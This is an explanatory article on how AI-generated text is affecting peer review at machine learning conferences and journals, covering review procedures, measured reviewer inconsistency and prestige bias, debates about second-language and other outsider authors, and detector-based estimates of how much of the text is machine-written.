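# AI-generated text in peer review and outsiders' chances of acceptance

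## How papers are judged and who counts as an outsider

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers read a manuscript, write a report and advise an editor or organiser whether to accept it. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that nearly all reviewers are unpaid and that many are graduate students or junior academics. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, both authors and reviewers have used language models, which are AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of the resulting text is AI-assisted, meaning that a person wrote or directed it and a model edited or partly drafted it, and some is AI-generated, meaning that a model wrote all or almost all of it.

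Researchers disagree about whether AI-generated text in peer review makes reviewing worse and how it affects outsiders, meaning authors whose language, institution, publication record or contacts lie outside the community that judges their work. A model can give such an author fluent English almost for free, but that fluency may lose its value, or arouse suspicion, once everyone can have it. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, a field that reviews most of its papers for conferences.

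### A paper's route through a conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of the papers. These figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study of large language models (LLMs) that Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran with the organisers.

An author that year first needed an account on OpenReview, the website that ICML and similar conferences use for submissions. Authors had to submit the title, abstract and list of authors by 23 January and the paper itself, eight pages plus references and appendices, by 28 January. Review at ICML is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, so the file could not include anything that identified its authors. One author of each paper also had to serve as a reviewer, unless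 none of them qualified under ICML's rules, which required at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author.

Some papers are desk-rejected, meaning rejected without full review, usually for breaking a rule on format, anonymity or duplicate submission. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a conference of similar standing, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 edition (ICLR, 2026). It desk-rejected 779, and authors withdrew another 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions but 39% of those that were neither desk-rejected nor withdrawn.

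At ICML, reviewers next bid for the papers they felt able to judge, and the organisers assigned each reviewer five or six. An area chair oversaw each paper's reviews and recommended a decision. The chair also checked that the paper had four qualified reviewers and made sure that at least three good-quality reviews came back. Reviewers had four weeks to rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state their own confidence from 1 to 5. ICML told them to consider writing style under presentation, and listed writing too poor to follow as one of the reasons for an overall score of 2. The quality of an author's English is therefore one of several things that reviewers are officially meant to consider.

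ICML then allowed three rounds of discussion (the authors' reply, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' follow-up), each of at most 5,000 characters. In *ICML 2026 Submission Experience*, the blogger lumliolum (2026) describes how this went for a theoretical paper they co-wrote. All four reviewers first gave it a 3, a weak reject. After the reply, two raised their scores to 4, a weak accept, but they had rated their confidence at only 3 and 2. The reviewer who claimed complete certainty stayed at 3, and the conference rejected the paper.

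To reach a decision, the area chair first discusses the paper with the reviewers, where the authors can't see, and then writes a meta-review that summarizes the arguments and makes a recommendation. ICML asked area chairs to weigh the content of the reviews and not just average the scores. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across papers, and the program chairs made the final decisions. Authors received the decisions on 30 April, three months after submitting.

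Other conferences vary the steps. ICLR publishes reviews as soon as they are ready, lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, and afterwards reveals who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. *Refining the Review Cycle*, from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), describes a 2026 change there that has area chairs write a first meta-review before authors reply.

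NeurIPS points to several journals in the field that accept papers on a rolling schedule, with no annual deadline. A journal editor can look for suitable experts one manuscript at a time, has no fixed number of slots to fill, and can ask for a revision and send it back to the reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) point out in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that conferences seldom offer this round of revision. A conference author whose paper has a fixable flaw often has to wait for another deadline and a new set of reviewers.

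In many sciences, researchers preview their work at conferences and publish the lasting record in a journal. In computer science the conference paper is the final publication, and Kim and colleagues note that it often carries as much prestige as a journal article, or more. The chairs of ICLR 2027 say that acceptance helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the influence of research may take years to show. Acceptance also qualifies a person to review. A newcomer whose paper is rejected therefore has one fewer publication to show employers and funders, and is still not qualified to review other people's work.

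### Where a language model can enter

People can use a language model at five points in this process: writing the paper, reading it for review, wording the review, judging the paper, and writing the area chair's summary. Conferences treat these uses very differently. ICML lets authors use models for writing and research if they take responsibility for the result. It had two policies for reviewers in 2026. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to assess a paper's quality or draft the critique.

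After the conference, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and area chairs anonymously. About half of the 1,311 reviewers who answered had used a model. Among these users, 73.8% had used it to polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to go through related work. Of reviewers under the permissive policy, 14.8% said a model had helped them identify strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. But 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Checking a proof involves both reading and judging it, so the boundary between the two is less clear in practice than in the policy. One respondent admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

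Area chairs get less attention, although their summary comes closest to the decision. Of the 160 who responded, 75 had used a model in the role, and 45.8% of those who described their use had combined the views of several reviewers with it. ICML's written instructions ban generative AI for area chairs "in any form", but Kim and colleagues report that area chairs received no specific guidance, which suggests that some were not told about the ban.

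Conference organisers can also use AI to generate reviews. Verma reports that, for its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-generated review alongside at least two human reviews.

We can learn little about one of these uses from evidence about another. A reviewer who uses a model to polish a finished report may change its wording but not the score, while a reviewer who asks a model for the paper's weaknesses lets it influence the judgment. An AI-text detector, software that estimates how much of a text a model wrote, analyzes only the words, so it cannot distinguish the two uses.

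### Four kinds of outsider

Authors can be outsiders for different reasons, and one author may be an outsider for several. Researchers seldom directly observe the traits that make someone an outsider. They use measurable proxies instead, and every proxy puts some people in the wrong group.

Studies usually infer whether authors work in a second language from the country of their institution. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, studied almost 80,000 ICLR reviews. They took the earliest institution on each author's OpenReview profile and grouped the countries by region and by whether Stanford University exempts their applicants from an English test. They call the match between country and language "deeply inexact". A Brazilian whose earliest listed institution is in London counts as an English-language author, while an American whose earliest is in Beijing does not. Within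 many countries, fluent academic English also belongs mainly to the upper class. By this measure, authors from countries whose applicants must take the test came to outnumber the others at ICLR between 2022 and 2023, so a linguistic outsider need not belong to a minority. Asking people about their language background would be more accurate. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and area chairs, and 66.8% of respondents had spent at least three years at an institution working mainly in English, but the survey was anonymous and did not link answers to the fate of respondents' own papers.

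Studies use rankings or lists to identify authors at little-known institutions. Researchers typically compare a top group with everyone else, which puts a solid regional university in the same category as one no reviewer has heard of. This comparison measures the advantage of being at a famous institution, and researchers can only infer from it the penalty for being at an obscure one.

Outsiders also include authors submitting to a venue for the first time, whom researchers identify from earlier submissions or publications. ICLR's chairs define "new authors" as people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. Their figures for 2026 use a rougher measure, papers with no author on the list of reviewers and officials. About 20% of submissions fell into this group. Organisers desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers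 with a listed author. (A quarter of 20% of 19,525 submissions is about 980, more than the 779 desk rejections in ICLR's own retrospective, so the conference must have counted differently in the two sets of figures.) The gap does not prove bias. The chairs say that many of these papers were clearly of low quality or machine-made, but that many were excellent. The group also includes some people who are not new to research, such as established scientists from other disciplines.

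Hardly any studies measure authors with no institution, and methods that infer language or prestige from an affiliation can't classify them. The nearest figure from ICLR is that about 15% of the papers without a reviewer among their authors had a single author, but a sole author may well have a university post. ICML and ICLR both warn of one small disadvantage, which is that an OpenReview account can take up to two weeks to activate without an institutional email address but activates immediately with one. Nobody seems to have counted how often these authors submit or how their papers fare.

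### Chance and prestige before language models

Peer review was not very reliable before language models, and any claim that they have made it less reliable needs to be measured against that baseline. The classic test took place at NeurIPS in 2014, when the program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the expected disagreement would have been 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

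To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the part that all reviewers of a paper share, *b* is how generous a given reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With generosity removed, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation, and the other half depends on who reviews the paper. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, since a prejudice they all held would also be included in *f*.

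Later studies have found similar results. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers and found 23% disagreement. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the papers had been reviewed a second time. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated 20–25% disagreement at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend over that period, which includes the first years of ChatGPT. Huang used public scores rather than duplicate reviews, and the method understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

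Chance does not favour anyone on average, but it is a greater risk for a newcomer with one paper than for a laboratory with ten submissions, which can expect its luck to even out. Still, Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that simply counted references would agree perfectly and still be wrong, and that some variation may keep one type of paper from being rejected everywhere. That protection could shrink if many reviewers came to rely on the same few models.

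Reviewers show prestige bias when they rate the same work more highly because of its author's institution or reputation. Tomkins and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on it in computer science at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Four people reviewed each paper, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive recommendation would therefore have a chance of about 35%, 35% or 41%, respectively. Reviewers who saw names were also more likely to bid to review papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they knew. The experiment stopped before discussion and decision, so the effect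 on actual acceptances is unknown.

Hiding names does not help every outsider. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomised 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s. Foreign authors, authors outside academia and those at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were. By contrast, *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports that scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly when ICLR, a machine learning conference, began to hide names. That finding compares different years, though, and other things may have changed too.

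Double-blind review is now standard at the large machine learning conferences, but reviewers can still find out who wrote a paper. ICML allows authors to post the same paper online under their own names, and can only ask reviewers not to look for it. Anonymity also doesn't hide how a paper is written, and Lepp and Smith observe that a missing plural "s" can be enough to make a reviewer think the author comes from another country.

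## The main views on AI text in peer review

People who write about AI text in peer review hold five main views. Two are about the quality of review, two are about outsiders, and one is about what a reader may ask of an author. Many people hold more than one.

### AI text uses up expert judgment

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, make the fullest case that AI text harms review. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Versus Better* that expert judgment is the scarce input to peer review, and that AI has made much of the rest easy to produce. An author can now draft a paper in days, but an editor still has to read it, decide whether it deserves review and, most often, reject it. The same four editors, writing as the Organization Science AI Task Force in *More Versus Better, Part III*, add that each weak submission that gets a review slot takes it from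 a serious manuscript.

In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, describes a "review death spiral" in which noisier reviewing gives authors more reason to submit poor work and hope for luck, and the extra submissions make reviewing noisier still. Hullman, who also edits for a journal, finds that poor AI-written papers are harder to catch on a quick skim than poor human-written ones because of their polish and technical detail.

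Hullman argues that a reviewer who runs a paper through a language model and forwards the output adds nothing, because careful authors already run their papers through one before submitting. AI can help a reviewer who has the expertise to check its suggestions, but a reviewer without that expertise passes on criticisms that the authors may already have considered and dismissed.

Others object on principle. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that a peer not only detects errors but also knows the field's disputes and fashions and can see what the author is trying to do. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, also in Times Higher Education, a former guest editor describes asking a journal's chief editor about a paper's reviews, which looked AI-generated. The chief editor replied that they counted as genuine unless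 the reviewers had ticked the box declaring AI use. The guest editor stood down rather than reject the paper based on those reviews, and fears that such reports will keep demanding the same structure, theory and statistical methods from everyone.

Authors who believe AI wrote their reviews describe a loss of trust. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* covers researchers who pulled their submissions from ICLR 2026. In Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, a doctoral student recalls getting two reports on an early submission and valuing both until someone else noticed that the more detailed and favourable one read like AI. Newcomers learn a field's standards partly from reviews, and may be the least able to tell when no expert wrote them. Not all of these authors want a ban. Times Higher Education's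 *My paper was probably reviewed by AI* accepts AI for spotting inconsistencies or plagiarism and rejects it only for producing whole reviews.

The *Organization Science* editors also worry about how future scholars will develop judgment. They regard research as a craft that people learn by struggling with data and arguments, and writing as a form of thinking. Junior authors later become reviewers, and in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, editor-in-chief Lamar Pierce warns that junior scholars who use AI without understanding its output may never become experts.

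### Overload and publication counts came first

Jana Thiel of EDHEC Business School found it "soul-crushing" to review a largely AI-generated paper that plagiarised earlier work. But in *In defense of more and better AI* (2026), her reply to the *Organization Science* editors, she argues that peer review has always had little spare capacity and that AI is "just the accelerant". *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, similarly argues that the root problem is that journals receive more manuscripts than the available reviewers can handle.

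The editors partly agree. Their task force explains why universities count publications even though everyone knows that counts are crude. A management scholar struggles to judge an accounting paper, and as a promotion case moves from the department to the provost, its readers know less and less about the work, but they can all understand a count. Counts also tracked quality to some extent when a good paper took years to produce, but they track it much less when a draft takes days. Pierce says he finds it hard to blame junior scholars for producing more when universities reward it.

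Judging scholars by their few best works, the obvious remedy, has a drawback for outsiders. Pierce notes that many public universities promote by publication count precisely to avoid biased assessments of research records. Although a count doesn't measure quality, it also doesn't depend on assessors' views of candidates they know.

AI may be part of the remedy if overload is the underlying problem. Thiel says that AI should in fairness be compared with a "tired, overloaded human operating on compressed time", not with an expert who has plenty of time. She also sees little sense in letting authors write with AI while reviewers must work unaided, and suggests that journals ask authors to consent to AI-assisted review. Her main proposal is an AI "co-editor", trained on a journal's published papers, that would separate a manuscript's style from its substance. An editor could learn from it, for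 example, that a contribution is new and sound but that its argument follows an unfamiliar order.

Thiel concedes that unclear writing sometimes reflects unclear thought, and that her co-editor would have to distinguish complex ideas in unfamiliar prose from vague ideas in wordy AI prose. She does not address the risk that a system trained on a journal's published papers could learn its past preferences along with its standards, and so favour the kind of author the journal has always accepted.

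Some people who have tried AI review report benefits. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Verma reports that participants in the 2026 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference found its AI-generated reviews useful, especially on technical accuracy, but thought they gave too much weight to small problems. Verma still doubts that models can be trusted as reviewers, partly because training gives them values, such as tolerance for others' views, that may not suit the task.

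*Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) argues that the problem is governance. Some funders, universities and publishers allow limited use of AI, others forbid it, and many have no clear rule, so reviewers decide on their own whether to use it, often in secret.

Hullman (2026) takes a middle position in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. She separates checks for basic integrity, such as fake citations or missing data, from checks that use a detectable feature, such as preregistration or statistical significance, as a stand-in for good science. Conferences could automate integrity checks with little controversy. Automating the second kind would lead authors to put effort into passing the check and neglect work that it does not reward, such as better theory. Since any automated check has this effect, she asks designers to state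 how they assume the feature relates to quality, so that researchers can debate that assumption.

### AI gives outsiders what insiders get from friends

Bruno Latour, the sociologist of science, opened his book *Science in Action* by acknowledging that he was not a native English speaker and had relied heavily on friends to revise his drafts. Lepp and Smith retell this to show how much a published text can depend on such help. An author without such friends has to pay an editor, spend more time or submit rougher prose. Those who see AI writing as an equaliser argue that a language model offers this help to anyone, at any hour and for almost nothing.

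AI may help outsiders more with the conventions of academic writing than with grammar. Thiel says that many second-language authors can write proper English and build an argument, but arrange it in ways that Anglo-American reviewers don't expect. Some academic traditions treat dense prose as a sign of seriousness, while others consider it bad writing. A student with a well-connected supervisor learns such rules from comments on drafts. Other authors might get similar advice from a model, and Thiel imagines her AI co-editor patiently explaining to authors, even rejected ones, where their manuscripts fall short.

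Some reviewers seem to judge the language instead of the research. A scholar named Mu complains in Times Higher Education's *‘Linguistic snobbery’ in peer review ‘hurts new researchers’* that reviewers who sense a second-language author respond to "the colour of the language". If wording alone can get sound papers rejected, better wording should get some of them accepted. Natalia Kucirkova, an education professor in Norway, takes this idea to its extreme in *AI writing tools will not fix academia’s language discrimination problem*. She imagines software that translates every paper from any language into the style of the target journal, and translates it again for each reader.

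Supporters also hope AI will improve evaluation. Elephant in the Lab's *AI as a tool to counteract anti-innovative scientific systems* presents AI as a way to lower barriers to contributing and to help evaluators notice risky, original work that citation counts miss.

If a conference accepts a roughly fixed share of papers, a tool that improves everyone's prose cannot raise everyone's chances of acceptance. Outsiders gain only if the tool improves their papers more than those of insiders, who already wrote fluent English and may also be better at using it. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that second-language teams and newcomers have so far gained little at their journal, although Thiel doubts that AI writing itself hurts their chances.

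### Suspicion becomes a new way to recognise outsiders

Lepp and Smith question whether bias will disappear along with the language that triggers it. In their account, a reviewer notices a feature of the text, associates it with a kind of author, and associates that kind of author with a certain quality of science. A language model can remove signs of imperfect English, but it leaves both associations in place. The reviewer can then apply them to a word like "delve", which language models overuse and which suggests that the author needed help with English.

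The argument draws on research in American schools by Flores and Rosa, who found that teachers and others could still hear racialised students as deficient even after the students changed how they spoke. Lepp and Smith expected something similar in science, where new tools might lead people to mark who belongs in new ways. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp objects that presenting AI as the solution puts the burden of change on second-language authors when the bias lies with their readers. Lepp also describes these biases as tools for efficiency. Reviewers under time pressure judge a paper by its style and their guess about its author because that is quicker than judging the science, so heavy workloads and suspicion can reinforce each other.

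A reviewer told Kucirkova herself that she "did not sound like a human". Declaring AI use may not protect authors who face such suspicion. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a preprint on disclosure rules, points out that journals ask authors to disclose AI use but give reviewers no guidance on how to interpret these disclosures. A reviewer may take one as a sign of less effort, a penalty that authors can avoid by staying silent. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety alone* adds that journals increasingly expect reviewers to identify AI-generated work without giving them reliable tools or fair procedures.

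Much of the public argument is about whether AI-text detectors wrongly flag second-language writers. Hullman says that audits of Pangram, a leading detector, do not support that charge. But Lepp and Smith's argument applies even when the flags are correct. An author might do all the research, draft the paper in Portuguese and have a model translate it. A perfect detector would flag the English as AI-generated, but a reader who took this as a sign of careless science would be wrong about the author.

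### Human prose can show that an author stands behind a paper

A reader may also have good reason to want human prose. Reviewers cannot watch the research being done, so they look for evidence that somebody chose the claims and can defend them. Journals have tried asking authors to declare their use of AI. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026), a journal editor and reviewer, reports that three reputable journals recently sent him papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required a declaration, but in each case it was missing or incomplete. When he raised this, the editors told him they would do nothing except let him mention it in a critical review.

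Hullman and Auyon Siddiq of the University of California, Los Angeles, offer reviewers a different response, the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, last updated on 10 September 2026. Its signers decline to review a paper when the version they receive suggests that its prose is "predominantly AI-generated". The suggested reply thanks the editor, declines under the Commitment and includes a link.

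Hullman and Siddiq give three main reasons:

- A paper is the most lasting record of a piece of research and the main way in which other scientists encounter it. Peer review normally assumes that the authors deliberately selected its claims and are prepared to defend them. Heavily AI-generated prose gives a reviewer less basis for that assumption.
- Expert judgment is scarce and submissions are surging, so the way reviewers spend their time affects what authors have an incentive to submit.
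- Reviewers are volunteers. Each may decide where to direct unpaid work, and may prefer papers that leave less doubt about the authors' engagement.

They want to push journals and conferences to find stronger assurances of accountability before sending papers out, so that reviewers no longer have to guess. They acknowledge that AI writing is an imperfect signal of the authors' involvement and that looking for it is not a long-term solution. They ask reviewers to have reasonable grounds and to know the weaknesses of their evidence, but they set no standard of evidence and recommend no method. They do not oppose generative AI in general or rule out its use in scientific writing. They do not suggest accepting or rejecting a paper on evidence of AI text alone, and they do not excuse reviewers who break their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to a detection service.

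The Commitment suits journals, whose reviewers can refuse an invitation, better than machine learning conferences that oblige authors to review.

The main objection is that the Commitment burdens people who need help with English. The author who had a paper translated from Portuguese may have chosen and checked every claim, yet the prose is predominantly AI-generated. A fluent author who put in no more thought doesn't face this problem. Hullman acknowledges elsewhere that policing AI text may burden second-language writers most, just as they start to compete on more equal terms.

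The Commitment applies only to predominantly AI-generated prose, so an author who writes a draft and has a model correct it should be safe. A reviewer's refusal also doesn't mean the paper is rejected, since the editor can ask someone else. And if venues established accountability another way, such as through a conversation with the authors, the translated paper could pass that test. But the Commitment makes no exception for translation, and the author has no chance to explain, because the exchange is between reviewer and editor. If many experts refuse, the paper waits longer or goes to less suitable reviewers. Hullman accepts that widespread refusals could make peer review much noisier for a time, but thinks the risk is worth taking.

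How strong the objection is depends on who uses AI to write. In another post, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Hullman models a conference that must decide whether to reject papers that a detector flags as fully AI-generated. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the thinking and the writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. If the detector flags nearly all papers of types B and C and almost none of type A, the chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is approximately

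P(B | flagged) ≈ *p*_B / (*p*_B + *p*_C)

where *p*_B and *p*_C are the shares of the two types among all authors. The conference should reject flagged papers only if this chance exceeds

*c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

where *c*_FP is the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and *c*_FN the cost of letting an unacceptable one through. With illustrative shares of 40% for type B and 20% for type C, the chance is two-thirds. If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong pass, the threshold is also two-thirds, so the decision is a toss-up. Raising type C to 25% lowers the chance to about 62%, and the conference should not reject on the flag alone.

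The model treats authors as one population, but the formula shows why language matters. If types B and C were equally common among second-language authors, a flag on one of their papers would indicate only an even chance of type B. A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote the paper cannot adjust for this. But refusing to review a paper harms an honest author less than rejecting it does, so a reviewer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a conference that rejects papers.

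Others deny that the origin of the prose matters. *In the AI era, the human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, published in Times Higher Education, argues that if a contribution is sound, rigorous and accurately cited, how it was produced is irrelevant to its value. Alcides Fonseca agrees in *AI-generated conference submissions* (2026), a thread on a mailing list for programming-language researchers, and opposes any duty to acknowledge AI use. He points out that models can help authors produce machine-checked proofs in reasonable time, which may be a reason to trust some AI-assisted papers more. This view is strongest where a reader can check the result without relying on the author, whereas a reviewer of interviews or fieldwork has to take much more on trust.

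Even sceptical reviewers may find something of value in AI-written submissions. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that such submissions often contain an interesting idea that he would like to see someone turn into a good paper.

### Where the views conflict

Several of these views are compatible. The *Organization Science* editors believe that AI text is straining review and that incentives are the deeper cause. Easier access to fluent English could help outsiders while suspicion of AI text hurts them, and the net effect would then depend on which is stronger. Hullman refuses to review mostly AI-written papers but wants conferences to run validated AI checks. The demand for accountability can also apply to reviewers. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the online forum LessWrong,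 objects to AI reviews because nobody can trace the judgment in them to a person.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether readers should treat AI prose as evidence about an author. Hullman and Siddiq regard this as a reasonable response to uncertainty, while Lepp and Smith see such inferences as a way for discrimination to persist. Both views could be right, because AI prose can be informative on average and still mislead readers about one group. Asking authors for human prose also brings back some of the language difficulties that AI had removed.

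Some of the disagreements are about facts:

- Did AI cause the growth in submissions, or did it speed up growth that publication counts were already driving?
- Do AI-assisted reviews catch more errors or fewer than the reviews that overloaded people would otherwise write, and do they change scores and decisions?
- Do outsiders who write with AI fare better than they would have without it?
- Do readers mark down a paper when they believe that AI wrote it, and do they suspect some groups of authors more than others?
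- How well does AI-generated prose predict that the authors did not do the thinking?
- Do automated reviewers share the prestige bias of human ones, or have biases of their own?

Better evidence would not settle the others, which are about values:

- Is it worse to turn away a sound paper or to spend an expert's time on an empty one, and by how much?
- When nobody can tell whether an author stands behind a text, should the author or the unpaid reviewer bear the cost?
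- Is writing part of the research, or only a way to deliver it?
- Should peer review mainly check results, or is it also a conversation that loses its point without a person on each side?
- Should outsiders have to adapt to a field's preferred style, even with free help, or should reviewers learn to read past it?

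## How much of the text is machine-written, and why it grew

Researchers mostly use the wording of finished papers and reviews to estimate how much of the text is AI-written. Some compare how often particular words occur, and others use a classifier, a program trained on examples of human and AI writing. These methods measure different things, which is one reason published figures range from a few percent to more than half.

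### Estimating a share from word counts

Language models use some words much more often than people do. Liang and colleagues built a statistical method on this fact, and Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) apply it to machine learning papers and reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* The method starts from two collections of text, one written by people and one by models, and counts how often each word occurs in each. It then treats a new text as a mixture of the two:

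*p*(*w*) = (1 − α) *p*_human(*w*) + α *p*_AI(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the chance that any given word of the new text is *w*, and α is the share of the text that came from a model. The estimate of α is the value that makes the words found in the text most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

In an invented example, people use "comprehensive" once in every 1,000 words of a review and models use it nine times. A batch of reviews with 10,000 words contains the word 30 times. We would expect 10 uses if people had written everything (α = 0) and 90 if models had (α = 1). The mixture predicts a rate of 0.001 + 0.008α, and 30 uses are most probable when this rate equals the observed 0.003, which gives α = 0.25. The best estimate is therefore that a quarter of the batch is AI text. Thirty uses are about 110 times as probable under this value as under α = 0.5, and more than 400,000 times as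 probable as under α = 0.

One word is a poor guide to a single review, though. If "comprehensive" appears once in a 500-word review, the estimate is 12.5%, and if it appears twice, the estimate is 37.5%. The real method reduces this problem by combining evidence from the whole vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues still use a cut-off, counting a document as AI-assisted if its estimated share is above 15%.

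They built their AI collection from the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed some text from other models, such as Claude or Gemini. The estimate could also be too high if people have picked up the models' typical words from reading so much AI text and use them in their own writing.

### Training a classifier

Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, makes the best-known classifier in this debate. It trains a neural network on many texts labelled as human or AI-generated to tell the two apart. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, who used Pangram to study *Organization Science*, the training penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, which makes false alarms about five times less likely.

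The program cuts a long text into segments of about 400 words and gives each a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Gartenberg and colleagues then average the scores, giving longer segments more weight. An abstract usually fits into one segment, and its score reflects both the program's confidence that AI was involved and its estimate of how much. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that a model wrote 60% of the abstract.

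Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which the economists Jabarian and Imas ran the detector Pangram on human texts and on texts from four recent models. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of the AI texts. Reviews that a person wrote and a model polished are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues report that when Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews, the detectors often labelled polished human reviews as AI-written. A count of "AI-generated" reviews may therefore include some in which a person did all the judging.

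A low score doesn't rule out heavy use of AI either. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline sections of their own article, find better phrasing and compare it with earlier research, and then revised the text extensively by hand. Pangram gave the article a score of 8.8% and classed it as fully human.

### Counts at conferences and a journal

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher who suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received, offered a bounty for an analysis of all the submissions and reviews at ICLR 2026. The company Pangram took up the offer. It classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Bradley Emi of Pangram, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, 2025; total from Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025).

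Pangram benefits if conferences worry about AI text, and Emi's post ends by urging them to adopt detection. But the company also ran the same program on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 of those human reviews as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms on purely human text cannot explain much of the 21%. This test cannot show how many of the 15,899 reviews began as a person's notes or draft, because reviewers in 2022 had no chatbot to turn their notes or drafts into reviews.

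The count could also be too low. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, observes that Pangram seems to have missed some reviews that a model clearly wrote. ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but its retrospective does not give the number of these reviews.

Pangram found less AI text in the papers. It classed 61% as mostly human-written, 9% as more than half AI text, and several hundred as fully AI-generated. ICLR had removed some of the worst papers before Pangram downloaded the submissions.

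Sharma and colleagues also found more AI text in reviews than in papers. At ICLR 2025, the latest edition they studied, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers were above their 15% threshold, and the share of reviews had almost doubled in a year. We can't put their figures and Pangram's on one trend line, because a review with a few polished paragraphs may count towards the 26.65%, but only a fully AI-generated one counts towards Pangram's 21%. The figures for papers are even harder to reconcile, since Pangram's is much higher, at 9%, despite requiring far more AI text. A year's growth may explain part of that difference, but the methods probably also treat long technical documents differently.

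At *Organization Science*, AI text is more common in submissions than in reviews. By February 2026, most submitted abstracts scored above 15% on Pangram, compared with just over 30% of reviews. Nearly all had scored below 15% before ChatGPT. Of the 4,715 papers first submitted after its release, 473 (10%) had abstracts that scored above 70%.

Abstracts are short and easy to write with a model, so Gartenberg and colleagues also scored 230 full manuscripts. Papers whose abstracts scored high for AI text tended to score high throughout, especially in the introduction, theory and discussion, and somewhat less in the methods and results. But papers varied a lot, and some with human-looking abstracts had heavily AI-written bodies. Abstract scores are therefore better for measuring the trend than for judging whether a particular author used AI.

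All these counts stop in early 2026 or before. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for the ICLR 2027 reviews, and ICLR has changed its rules since Pangram's count. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use a model to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model along with the review. If reviewers comply, the organisers will be able to compare what a person thought with what a model added, which no detector can do from the finished text.

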